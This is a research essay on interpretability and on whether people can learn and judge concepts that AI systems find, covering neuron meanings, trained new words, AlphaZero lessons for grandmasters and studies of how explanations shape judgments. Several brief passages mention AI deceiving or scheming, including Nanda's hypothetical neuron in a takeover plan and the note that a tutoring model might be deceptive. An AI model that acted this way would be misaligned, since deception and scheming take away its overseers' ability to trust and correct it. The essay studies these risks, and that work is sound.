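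### Does each neuron have one meaning?

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay which argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Cammarata had helped to popularise superposition. One of its best-known illustrations was a neuron in an image model that responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He looked at the pictures again and, after a few seconds, saw that they shared a V shape. The neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

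He thinks most of the remaining mixtures come from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gains new meanings related to ones it already has. A neuron that responded to the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A person can see how "iy" and "do it yourself" are related only if they know the intermediate step.

In 2023, Cammarata's team at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a newer model, he counted neuron poles, apparently treating a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. A preliminary audit suggests that roughly 90% of these poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

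In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi points out that the rise from 1.7% to 90% doesn't compare like with like. The two figures come from different models and different standards. In 2023 a neuron counted only if a short explanation by GPT-4 predicted more than half of the variation in its activation, which is much stricter than having one main function with a few offshoots. *NeuronScope* (2026) shows how much the result depends on the method of counting. It breaks a neuron's behaviour into separate conditions and groups the similar ones. In one layer of the model Llama-3.1-8b, it found about five groups per neuron. A researcher could likewise count "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself" as one meaning or three.

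Independent work supports the more modest claim that neurons are worth reading directly. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons can describe a language model's computations as sparsely as an autoencoder's features can.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that he thinks it defines a single meaning too loosely. His larger objection is that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete understanding. For example, the neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world whenever it fires together with a neuron for socks.

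Nanda's objection matters for value judgments even if no AI is scheming. Suppose a neuron tracks the hospital quantity in 95% of the cases that activate it and something else in the rest. A doctor who looked at the cases that activate the neuron most strongly could form a sound opinion of the quantity, but the AI would also use the neuron in the other 5%, which she never saw.

Cammarata's percentages also come from language models, which learn from human writing and are therefore likely to form human concepts. One neuron he describes tracks the righteousness people feel when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative. English has no word for this feeling, but most people recognise it at once and could say whether they approve of it. A model trained on protein sequences or blood tests is much less likely to form concepts that people recognise so easily.

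A new concept might look like a failure of interpretability. A commenter on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* imagines researchers who have never heard of entropy (roughly, a measure of disorder) finding a neuron that detects it. The neuron responds more when a system gets warmer, but sometimes also when two gases mix, so they conclude that it has several unrelated meanings. The hospital quantity could be among the 2–4% that nobody understands, or it could have a familiar label that fits most of its examples.

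### New words for machine concepts

If no existing word fits a concept, people could invent one. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines divide up the world differently, so people need new words for the concepts the two don't share. A familiar label encourages people to think they already understand the concept. In 2017 OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron" that seemed to track whether a text was positive or negative. Calling it "sentiment-M", with M for machine, would remind researchers that it may differ from human sentiment in ways they haven't discovered.

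Hewitt and colleagues argue that new words are useful because long descriptions are hard to use, though they accept that people may be able to describe anything with enough existing words. Someone who had to describe a house every time she mentioned one would struggle to talk about houseboats. They also accept that naming a concept doesn't mean understanding it, and say that a new word is useful only if the people meant to learn it can understand the concept. A new word gives the patient the first of the four grades of understanding, the ability to refer to the quantity.

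A later paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), shows how to train such a word. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. The researchers added one new word to the model Gemma. They took 700 questions, added to each a request such as "Give me a ___ answer" with the new word in the blank, and paired each question with answers that showed the intended concept and answers that didn't. They then adjusted only the new word's numbers until the word made Gemma produce answers that showed the concept.

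They did this for seven simple concepts, including short answers, flattery and wrong answers. On 100 new questions, the words closed an average of 92% of the gap between Gemma's normal answers and the training examples. The researchers then asked Gemma what each word meant. To check a definition, they replaced the word with it in the request and measured whether Gemma's answers changed in the same way, a method they call plug-in evaluation. Long definitions, which a second model compiled from Gemma's replies to a questionnaire, closed 83% of the gap on average. The first synonym Gemma offered closed 25%, and the best one closed 39%.

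Gemma suggested "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant "in a single sentence". When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The effect was even larger in Gemini, a different model, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. English speakers wouldn't expect "lack" to have this effect. The researchers call it a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that has the right effect on machines but is uninformative to people.

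The long definitions have a similar problem. The one for "wrong answers" scored 127%, so it produced more wrongness than the training examples did. But it includes instructions to be confused or unhelpful, to answer with a random word or string of characters, and to leave sentences unfinished. A person who read it would picture a broken machine and might never guess that the word originally stood for incorrect answers. Plug-in evaluation tests whether a machine can follow a definition, so researchers would have to test the definition on people to find out whether it is good enough for a value judgment.

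All seven were human concepts. The same paper also describes a word trained for a concept that no person could apply by reading the answers. The concept covers answers to which a stronger model, Gemini, would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma succeeded 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% with only a few examples. So a word can transfer an unfamiliar concept from one model to another without teaching people who read the same sentence anything about it.

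### Signs that a concept is missing

A person who has to judge the hospital quantity at least knows that it exists. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) look for signs that people's concepts are incomplete before anyone has found the missing concept. They imagine someone who believes the Earth is flat and describes every place by its distances from the North and South Poles. He expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. If he dives into the ocean, both shrink, and he can't make sense of this until he has the concept of depth.

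The method compares people's concepts with the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in a model. It gives every pair a similarity between −1 and 1. Let *Z* be the similarity between two known concepts, and let *S*₁ and *S*₂ be the similarities between each of them and some unnamed feature. The three are "frustrated" if:

sign(*Z*) ≠ sign(*S*₁ × *S*₂)

Suppose doctors think of pain and drowsiness as opposites, because painkillers reduce one and increase the other, and *Z* is −0.6. The AI uses a feature with a similarity of 0.5 to pain and 0.7 to drowsiness. The product is +0.35, but *Z* is negative. It is odd for one feature to resemble two opposites. The pair's score is the size of this product for the feature that contradicts *Z* most strongly. If that is this feature, the score is 0.35.

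Similarity here has to take the model's prediction into account. Parisini and colleagues give more weight to directions in the model's activity that affect its answer, especially when the answer could go either way. In 50 simulations of a flat Earth and 50 of a round one, the weighted score was higher for the round Earth (*p* = 0.005), but ordinary geometric similarity did not clearly differ (*p* = 0.12).

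They also simulated 600 datasets and controlled how a hidden concept related to the known ones. When the hidden concept contradicted the known ones, a model limited to the known concepts made worse predictions and estimated those concepts less accurately. An unrestricted model did about equally well whether the hidden concept contradicted or reinforced the known ones. This suggests that a missing concept can worsen judgments that don't seem to involve it. For example, a doctor who lacked the hospital quantity might also misread a patient's pain.

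The evidence from real data is weaker. The concepts were positive sentiment, negative sentiment and intensity for detecting sarcasm in 28,000 headlines, and white upperparts, a gull-like shape and a solid wing pattern for telling gulls from terns. In both tasks, frustration between the first two concepts was higher when the researchers withheld the third than when they included it. The *p*-value was 0.0488 each time, only just below the usual threshold of 0.05. People already had the missing concepts, so the experiments don't show that the method can find one that nobody has.

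The score also can't identify the missing concept, and it isn't designed to detect a concept unrelated to the known ones. Even so, a warning would help close the gap in the value data, because people can't ask for a judgment about something they don't suspect exists. In the hospital, a high score for pain and drowsiness would give doctors a reason to look for the third thing before relying on old judgments about the first two.

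### What a judge gains

Interpretability helps most directly with sorting new cases, the third grade of understanding. Researchers can show a doctor records that activate the feature strongly, weakly and not at all, much as Simon and Zou did for Claude. She might see what the activating records have in common, as Cammarata saw the V shape. Researchers can then ask her to predict the feature's activation for new patients and measure how often she is right, so nobody has to take her word that she understands. Researchers have already tried to teach chess grandmasters concepts from the program AlphaZero. If the doctor never sees what the records have in common, she can still sort patients by relying on the feature as an instrument.

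Interpretability also helps with effects, the second grade, though less directly. Simon and Zou tested three features that respond when the amino acid glycine appears at every third position, a pattern found in collagen. When they strengthened these features at a single glycine, the model became more likely to predict another glycine three positions later. Strengthening features for glycine in general changed the prediction only at the position where they intervened. These experiments show that the first three features carry the repeating pattern.

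But this changed only the model's prediction, not a protein. If researchers strengthen the hospital feature and the model predicts fewer deaths, they have learned what the AI predicts will happen to patients, which may be wrong. This is still a valuable check on honesty. If the AI's output states that a treatment doesn't affect stroke risk, but strengthening the feature that the treatment raises makes the model predict more strokes, somebody should ask why. Doctors still need a trial to find out what happens to patients.

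Very little of this bears on final value, the *r*(*o*) in de Font-Reaulx's formula, though one experiment does concern value of a kind. In their first paper, Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma score its own answers and trained a new word on the best and worst of them, so that the word stood for a good answer by Gemma's own scoring. When they used the word to ask for "extremely good" responses, Gemma scored the answers 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not good" ones. A request for a good tiramisu recipe produced effusive writing, and the opposite request produced a refusal. A person can learn from this what Gemma rates highly and decide whether she agrees. A similar word might show that an AI treats the hospital quantity as good, but that wouldn't make it good.

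Similarity between features is a better clue. Simon and Zou grouped features by their concept vectors and found that those with related biological roles tended to be close together, including a group that had no label in Swiss-Prot. If the hospital feature were close to features for pain and distress, the patient would have reason to suspect that the quantity was a form of suffering. She could draw on her view that suffering is bad for its own sake. The clue would be weak, because features can also be close together when the things they represent tend to occur in the same patients.

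A reassuring result would be even weaker evidence. Training a model to predict recovery rewards it for representing how a condition feels only if the feeling helps to predict recovery. Researchers could understand every neuron in the model and find nothing that resembled suffering, even if the quantity was a kind of suffering that patients couldn't report. Their account of the AI's concept would be complete, but the concept itself might leave out what makes the quantity morally significant.

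## Can people be taught concepts that an AI found?

A doctor who looks through the records that activate a feature is more or less teaching herself. Researchers could also teach her, by choosing the examples she sees and testing what she can do afterwards. In the most ambitious teaching of this kind so far, four of the world's strongest chess players studied material from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had learned the game by playing against itself.

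### Finding ideas inside a chess program

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero uses and people don't. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning that it helps with some task and includes nothing irrelevant.

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which evaluates a position and suggests moves, with a search that tries out long sequences of moves and replies. By the time it picks a line of play, it has also examined many lines that it rates lower. Schut and colleagues assumed that if a plan has an idea behind it, the idea will show up more strongly along the chosen line than along the others. They therefore looked for a concept vector *v* by solving this problem:

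minimise ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ for every *t* up to *T*

Here *z*ₜ⁺ is the list of numbers in one layer of the network after *t* moves of the chosen line, *z*ₜ⁻ is the same list for a lower-rated line, and *T* is the length of the lines. The product *v* · *z* multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, so it measures how strongly a position shows the concept. The term ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in *v*. Keeping it small pushes most entries to zero, which helps exclude anything irrelevant. The inequality as written would allow a vector of zeros, so it needs some margin. If the plan works by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed.

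This is a convex optimisation problem, so a solution that no small change improves is the best one there is. Nobody has to name the concept or supply labelled examples of it, because AlphaZero's ranking of the lines provides the contrast. A medical AI that ranks treatment plans would provide a similar contrast, so researchers could in principle look for the hospital quantity in the same way.

To decide where to look, Schut and colleagues picked out positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one strong enough to score about 61% against the other, disagreed about the best move. They also compared the network's activity on AlphaZero's games with its activity on games between human grandmasters. In one late layer, the activity spanned 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. The extra directions suggested that the layer might hold ideas missing from human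 play, so they searched there and in one other layer with a similar surplus.

### Two filters

Most of the vectors Schut and colleagues found were no use for teaching. Some stood for familiar ideas, and others applied to only one position. To filter these out, they first tried teaching each concept to another AI, an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the positions that exemplified the concept. They trained this student on some of those positions and tested it on the rest, then compared the results with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Good examples of a concept taught the student much more than random positions did, and brief training on them could replace between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of ordinary training. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

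The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each concept vector from the main directions in AlphaZero's games, and from the same number in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every number of directions they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters.

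A concept can pass the novelty test and still be close to things people know, because the test measures whether a pattern is present in human games, not whether a person could grasp it or has ever thought of it. Schut and colleagues accept that a new concept may be related to old ones, such as giving up a piece for a long-term advantage. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* also reports that researchers could detect many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, although it had never seen a human game. So the new concepts were probably fairly close to what the grandmasters already knew.

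### Four grandmasters

The four players were all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts, with a different set for each player, in three phases:

1. The player tried to solve four puzzles for each concept. A puzzle was a position in which the player had to find the best continuation.
2. The player saw the same puzzles again, this time with the moves AlphaZero would have played.
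3. The player tried to solve new puzzles based on the same concepts.

The researchers did not explain anything in words or tell the players which puzzles belonged together. Chess coaches often teach similarly, by setting puzzles on a theme.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
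| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

Together the four players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. For the fourth player, the paper gives a gain of 6 points, which fits 7 of 16 (44%) better than 7 of 15.

In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to induce Black to advance a pawn, then moved it to the same square one move later. The pawn's advance left Black's king slightly exposed. Several moves later, this allowed White to give up the queen, which players count as worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six between them, and still come out ahead. If the pawn had not advanced, White would have been in a losing position. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards, and described one of AlphaZero's ideas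 as useful but "not natural".

Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what this puzzle has in common with the others for the same concept. They loosely describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term goals, and warn that this description may miss something. If the player did learn the concept, they learned something that nobody involved could put into words.

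### How much the scores prove

The scores are encouraging, but they are weak evidence for a general claim. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles in total, which apparently counts the first set twice, since each score is based on only 12 to 16. One puzzle is therefore worth six to eight percentage points, and the fourth grandmaster improved by only one puzzle. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain was statistically significant. But if each of the ten changes had been equally likely to be a rise or a fall, eight or more would have been rises about 5% of the time.

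The players also got different puzzles before and after the lesson, so that they couldn't answer from memory. The researchers assigned the puzzles to the two phases at random, but with four puzzles per concept, one player could well have been given an easier set after the lesson.

The experiment with people most needed a comparison group, like the random positions used as a control for the AI student. Four other grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles and then taken the same final test. If they had improved just as much, that would have meant the players had learned to look for strange moves, not any particular concept. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but answer that players at this level look for strange moves anyway.

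Finally, an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. This is a sensible standard in chess, where the program is far stronger than any person, but it doesn't directly test whether someone has the concept. A player could find the move for an unrelated reason, or understand the concept but prefer another good move that applies it. Nobody asked the players to say which new positions involved the concept. That would have tested the third grade of understanding, sorting new cases.

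The study makes it plausible that experts can learn an AI's concept from examples alone. However, feedback on values usually comes from large numbers of people who are not top experts in any field.

### Passing a discovery on

In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary people could learn a machine's strategy and pass it on after the machine was removed. They recruited 1,155 participants to play a game on small networks. Each player made ten moves between nodes, and each link they followed changed their score by −50 to +400 points. The best strategy was to accept several losses early, because only this route led to the links worth 400. People tend to avoid losses, so the researchers expected them to miss this strategy.

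The experiment had 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Half of the populations were entirely human. In the other half, the first generation consisted of five people and three copies of a learning program. People in the first generation practised on six networks in five minutes, while the program trained on 1,000 in the same time and found the best strategy. Each player in a later generation saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from, without knowing whether it was a person or a machine. The learner watched that player's moves, copied them, then tried the same networks alone. Every network was new to the learner, so memorising a route was no help.

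In the all-human populations, one person out of 600 discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the mixed populations it spread easily. People kept using it in every generation in nine of the 15, and in the other six it lasted at least one generation before disappearing. The mixed populations kept an advantage after the machines had gone, though it shrank from about 405 points in the first generation without them to about 229 in the last.

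The researchers also asked players to write down their approach. In the mixed populations, about 30% to 50% of each generation mentioned accepting losses on purpose. Nobody passed these notes on, so the players who mentioned this had mostly worked out the principle from watching moves. The others may have understood it without mentioning it, or they may have missed it. This matters for value judgments because a person who copies moves without seeing the principle behind them can't say whether she approves of it.

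The experiment is much larger than the chess study and has a control group, which the chess study lacked. However, the idea of accepting an early loss for a later gain was hardly new to anyone. People do this when they pay for driving lessons. The participants had trouble finding the strategy in this game, but they needed no new concept to follow it once they saw it.

Brinkmann and colleagues argue that a machine's discovery lasts among people only if it is hard for them to find, easy enough to learn, and visibly better than what they already do. They say the success of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, hasn't yet given scientists new intuitions of their own. The visible advantage matters most here. In the experiment, 86.7% of participants chose to learn from the highest scorer available, and in the first generation after the machines, 90% of players in the mixed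 populations chose a machine. An earlier version of the paper, *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025), describes a simulation in which the machines made no lasting difference when learners copied a random member of the previous generation instead.

So people learned from the machines because scores showed them whom to copy. A patient who wants to know whether the hospital quantity is good for its own sake has no such score. She may be able to see which doctor's patients go home soonest, but not which doctor is right about what the quantity is worth.

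### When explanations don't teach

The chess players and the network players learned by watching. A language model can also explain, which ought to make it a better teacher. Whether its explanations work is an old question in a new form. In 1988 the computer scientist Donald Michie divided machine learning into three grades:

- **Weak.** The system gets better at its task as it sees more data, but explains nothing.
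- **Strong.** It also states what it has learned in symbols that people can read.
- **Ultra-strong.** Its explanations make people measurably better at new cases than they would have become by studying examples alone.

The network that found the double pendulum's four unnamed variables was weak in this sense, but its successor is closer to strong because it gives formulas for its variables.

Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, write the test for the third grade as a subtraction:

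*E* = τ(explained) − τ(unaided)

Each τ is a group's average score on new problems. One group studies examples with the machine's explanations, and the other studies the examples alone. A system can count as ultra-strong, Michie's highest standard, only if *E* is positive by more than chance would explain. The AlphaZero study had no group that studied the examples alone, so there is no second score to subtract, and the study can't show that the program meets this standard.

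Ai and colleagues wanted to know whether language models could write the explanations. Earlier projects had taught people a winning strategy for a simple game and helped them to rediscover a sorting algorithm, but experts had to design the explanations by hand. In the new study, the task was to find a single faulty part in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best first test splits the suspects as evenly as it can. If a fraction *p* of the suspects falls on the smaller side of the split, the test is expected to provide this much information:

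*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

With eight suspects, a test that divides them four and four gives 1 bit of information, while a test that separates one from the other seven gives about 0.54 bits. Participants' scores depended on how close their test came to the best one available.

A learning program first worked out the strategy as a set of logical rules. Language models then translated the rules into plain English, another model combined the translations into an explanation, and a panel of models scored the results. The panel rated these explanations above the hand-made ones that had successfully taught people in the earlier projects. Human experts made the final choice. They were needed because, for one of the three lessons, several explanations with high scores failed to account for the structure of the circuit, a serious mistake.

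The analysis covered 144 people, of whom 40 studied alone, 62 read the language models' explanations and 42 read short ones by experts. All then attempted problems about circuits, blocked water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list, which call for the same strategy. The three groups did not differ significantly on any of these (*p* = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41). The groups may have been too small to reveal a modest benefit, but there was no sign of the large one a developer might have expected from the panel's marks.

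When Ai and colleagues looked only at the 56 people who had done well on their first problem, the experts' explanations did help with circuits, by about one standard deviation compared with studying alone. The language models' explanations still didn't. They hadn't planned this comparison, so the result is only suggestive. They suspect that the models' explanations were too long and took more effort to read than the problem took to solve, whereas the experts had kept to the central rule.

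The models dated from early 2025, and newer ones may well write better lessons. But the strategy was easy and familiar to anyone who has played Twenty Questions, and a quantity that no doctor has ever thought of would probably be no simpler to explain. The marking is a bigger worry because, as with Gemma's definitions of its new words, success with other models doesn't show that an explanation will work on patients.

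### A teacher that keeps track of the learner

A good human teacher would have noticed that some participants were lost. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models should do the same. In agentic interpretability, a model holds a long conversation with a person and works out what she knows and where she is confused. It uses this to choose what to explain next and to offer help she hasn't asked for. She also comes to understand the model better.

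The proposal borrows from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who thought that people learn best from tasks slightly too hard for them to manage alone. Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It might find that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow manoeuvring, then set puzzles at that level and answer questions about them. Without such a tutor, the four grandmasters saw AlphaZero's moves but couldn't ask what it would have done against a different reply. Schut and colleagues suggest allowing such questions as an improvement. The model and the player could also refer to the new concept by an invented word, like those that Hewitt and colleagues trained.

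To check whether the teaching has worked, Kim and colleagues suggest having the learner guess the concept's value for new examples and counting how often her guess, *ĉ*, matches the true value, *c*. The same kind of test would suit the doctor with her patients' records. For a chess concept, the learner would look at new positions and say which of them involve it, which the grandmasters never had to do.

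The test targets the third grade of understanding, but it needs carefully chosen examples. Suppose the hospital quantity is high in almost everyone over 80 and low in almost everyone else. A doctor who had only learned to guess it from age would pass easily. If somebody then asked her whether lowering the quantity would be good, she would in effect be giving her opinion of old age. The test therefore has to include young patients in whom the quantity is high and old patients in whom it is low, and score those cases separately.

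The source of the right answers also matters. Kim and colleagues say that their approach relies on a cooperative model and may be the wrong tool where the stakes are high and the model might be deceptive. Even a model that isn't deceptive may be unable to explain its own behavior, much as native speakers can use a grammatical rule they can't state. Researchers can reduce both problems by taking *c* from measurements of the model's internal activity instead of from what it says. If the model then taught the doctor a false version of the concept, the doctor would keep failing the test.

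No experiment has tested this proposal yet. Evaluating it will be slow, because every learner has a different conversation and results are hard to reproduce. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of learners during development, to save time and money. In the circuit study, however, the models that graded explanations were poor judges of what would help people. Grading explanations is a different task from standing in for a learner, but the result is still a reason for caution.

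### Lessons with the goal already fixed

Every task in these studies came with a goal. The grandmasters were trying to win, the network players to collect points, and the circuit testers to find the fault quickly. The learners never had to decide whether the new concept mattered morally, or whether it mattered at all apart from the goal. Being given a goal is also normal for the AI systems that make such discoveries. King (2026) observes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that people generally give a predictive AI both its problem and its measure of success.

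The players did change their minds about what things were worth, but only about their instrumental value. A grandmaster who accepts AlphaZero's sacrifice has learned that a queen can be worth less than a knight, a bishop and a weakness in front of the enemy king. A network player who follows the machine has learned to welcome a loss of 50 points. In de Font-Reaulx's formula, the players revised their estimates of what leads to what, while the final value *r*(*o*) stayed at zero, since no one thinks that an exposed king in chess is bad for its own sake. The studies therefore suggest that people can learn the instrumental value of something unfamiliar, even against strong habits, but they provide no evidence about final value or moral status.

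A moral question could arise even in chess. Schut and colleagues remark that human players exploit their opponents' limited time and energy, whereas AlphaZero was trained only to find the best moves. Suppose a program trained against people discovered a pattern of play that won by wearing them out. A grandmaster could learn to recognise and use the pattern, and could score 100% on the final puzzles, but the score would not show whether this is a decent way to beat a tired 75-year-old. The grandmaster could probably answer that question anyway, because fairness and exhaustion are familiar ideas.

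Fixing the goal in advance also affects which concepts people are taught. The teachability filter kept a concept only if learning it helped another AI choose AlphaZero's moves. If a hospital team copied this method and kept only concepts that helped a second AI predict recovery, it would discard a vector for any suffering that didn't affect recovery, and patients would never be told about that concept.

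Schut and colleagues chose world champions as their pupils because they suspected that only people at the frontier of chess could learn something beyond it. If only a few specialists can learn the hospital quantity, only they will be able to judge it directly. This does no harm in chess, where everyone agrees on what counts as winning. But medical specialists may understand a quantity better than their patients do and still disagree with them about how to live with it.

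### The missing experiment

A limited search found no studies in which people gave moral judgments about a concept that an AI had taught them. Such a study wouldn't be especially hard to design. Researchers could take a pattern that a model had found in, say, workplace records, teach it to one group through examples, and tell a second group only about its effects. After checking that the first group could recognise the pattern in new cases, they would ask both groups to judge pairs of cases that had identical effects but differed in whether they showed the pattern. If only the first group consistently judged the two cases differently, the concept itself would have affected their judgments.

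The researchers would also have to vary what the AI said about right and wrong while teaching. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), the closest study the search found, gives a reason for this. It presented 165 people with moral dilemmas, along with answers that went against generally accepted moral norms. The answers came from a human majority, an AI that answered briefly, or an AI that also explained its choices. The AI that explained its choices shifted people's judgments about as much as the human majority did, even though the dilemmas involved no new concept and participants could have relied on their existing beliefs.

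## Do explanations inform people's judgments or steer them?

Unlike the people in the AI-conformity experiment, a patient has no existing view of the hospital quantity when somebody explains it to her. She forms her judgment during the explanation and the questions that follow, so both can influence it.

### Judgments made on the spot

In *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* (1991), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff compares two views of how people answer when researchers ask what something is worth to them. On one view, people have an answer ready for any question, and the researcher only has to word the question clearly. On the other, people have ready answers only to familiar questions and work out the rest from a few general values when asked. Fischhoff lists conditions that make a ready answer more likely, such as having experienced the consequences and heard others discuss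 the matter. Most people can therefore say at once whether they would like a shorter commute, but the hospital quantity meets neither condition.

People can work out an answer with de Font-Reaulx's formula. But few can keep every effect in mind, and the question influences which ones they think of. A patient may think of her savings if a doctor asks whether a treatment is worth the money, and of her children if he asks whether it is worth the risk. She could give two different answers without changing any of her values.

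*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews two decades of evidence that people often construct their preferences while answering questions about them. In the best-known experiments, people compare a bet that offers a good chance of a small prize with a long shot at a large one. Many choose the safer bet but then ask a higher price to sell the long shot. Their choices and prices should reflect the same preference, but they imply opposite ones, even though money and odds are far more familiar than anything an AI is likely to discover.

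Constructed judgments can still have value. Someone who makes a will may work out many of her wishes while the solicitor questions her, and they are still her wishes. But it would be worrying if she would have left the house to somebody else after talking to a different solicitor. Similarly, an explanation informs the patient's judgment to the extent that the judgment would change if the facts about the quantity were different, and steers it to the extent that it would change if the same facts were presented differently.

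### What people made of nanotechnology

In *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (2008), Kahan, Braman and colleagues questioned 1,862 Americans about nanotechnology, which involves making things at the scale of atoms and molecules. They later published the experiment in a journal as *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009). About 1,500 participants read only a short definition. Just over 80% of them had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology before, but 89% were willing to say whether its benefits or its risks would be greater.

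The other 350 or so also read one paragraph about possible benefits, such as new treatments for disease, and one about possible harms, such as particles that might be dangerous to breathe in. The researchers scored opinions from 1 (the risks are much greater) to 4 (the benefits are much greater). The average was 2.66 without the two paragraphs and 2.65 with them, so the information seemed to have had no effect.

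The balanced paragraphs had moved people in opposite directions. Among people who favoured free markets and established authority, the average was 2.65 without the paragraphs and 2.81 with them. Among people who favoured equality and collective responsibility, it was 2.73 without them and 2.57 with them. The two groups roughly agreed when they knew almost nothing about the subject but disagreed after reading the same text.

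These are small shifts on a four-point scale, and the researchers used one-tailed tests, which reach statistical significance more easily. Both groups stayed above the midpoint of 2.5, so on average they still expected the benefits to be greater. The experiment is good evidence that balanced information can divide people, but not that it makes their opinions arbitrary.

It also shows why developers should be careful about relying on people who already understand a concept. Of the participants who already knew something about nanotechnology, 81% expected its benefits to outweigh its risks, compared with 47% of the rest. But the informed participants were also less worried about mad cow disease, guns and the internet, and learning about nanotechnology can hardly have caused that. People who worry less about such risks are probably keener to read about new technology, so their knowledge may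 not be what made them optimistic. If only enthusiasts learn what the hospital quantity is, their approval may likewise reflect their enthusiasm more than the quantity itself.

*Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) describes two related experiments. In one, researchers attributed the arguments to fictional experts, and people tended to side with the expert who seemed to share their values, whichever position that expert took. When such experts appeared on both sides, the views of people with different values moved closer together. In the other, researchers varied which use of nanotechnology they emphasised. When the example was consumer goods, people who admired commerce saw more benefit in the technology and people who distrusted commerce saw more risk. An example about monitoring pollution had the opposite effect on both groups.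 A lesson about the hospital quantity also has to begin with some example, and beginning with a cancer ward could produce a different verdict from beginning with a cosmetic clinic.

In later studies, sources and context still affect how people use new information, but the results are more hopeful about what information can do. Bolsen and Druckman (2015), in *Counteracting the Politicization of Science*, ran experiments on carbon nanotubes and fracking. Warning people in advance that others would politicise the science weakened the effect of politicisation and strengthened the effect of information about the scientific consensus. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, gave people evidence about issues such as gun control and the minimum wage, and found no sign that evidence people disliked pushed their views in the opposite direction.

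Researchers also disagree about why people with different values respond differently. Druckman and McGrath (2018) argue in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation* that people who seem to reject unwelcome facts may be trying to be accurate but trusting different sources. If so, someone who rejects a fact from a source they distrust may accept it from another.

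### Feeling that one understands

A patient who felt unsure about the hospital quantity could decline to judge it, but people are often unaware of how little they understand. *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (Rozenblit and Keil, 2002) asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. Participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices work and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell because writing the explanations had shown them gaps in their understanding. Rozenblit and Keil call this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for procedures and the plots of films.

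In 2013 Fernbach and colleagues reported the same effect for political policies, and also found that people became more moderate after trying to explain how a policy would work. Three later replications did not find this shift towards moderation. So asking a patient to explain the quantity may show that she doesn't understand it, but realising this may not change her verdict.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Illusions of Understanding in Scientific Research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) apply the idea to research. They argue that scientists who use AI may think they understand the world better than they do, and may think they are exploring every possible question when they are exploring only those that suit their tools. They don't test this experimentally, but the hospital is a good example of the danger. A team whose model predicts recovery very well could come to believe that recovery is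 all that matters about the quantity.

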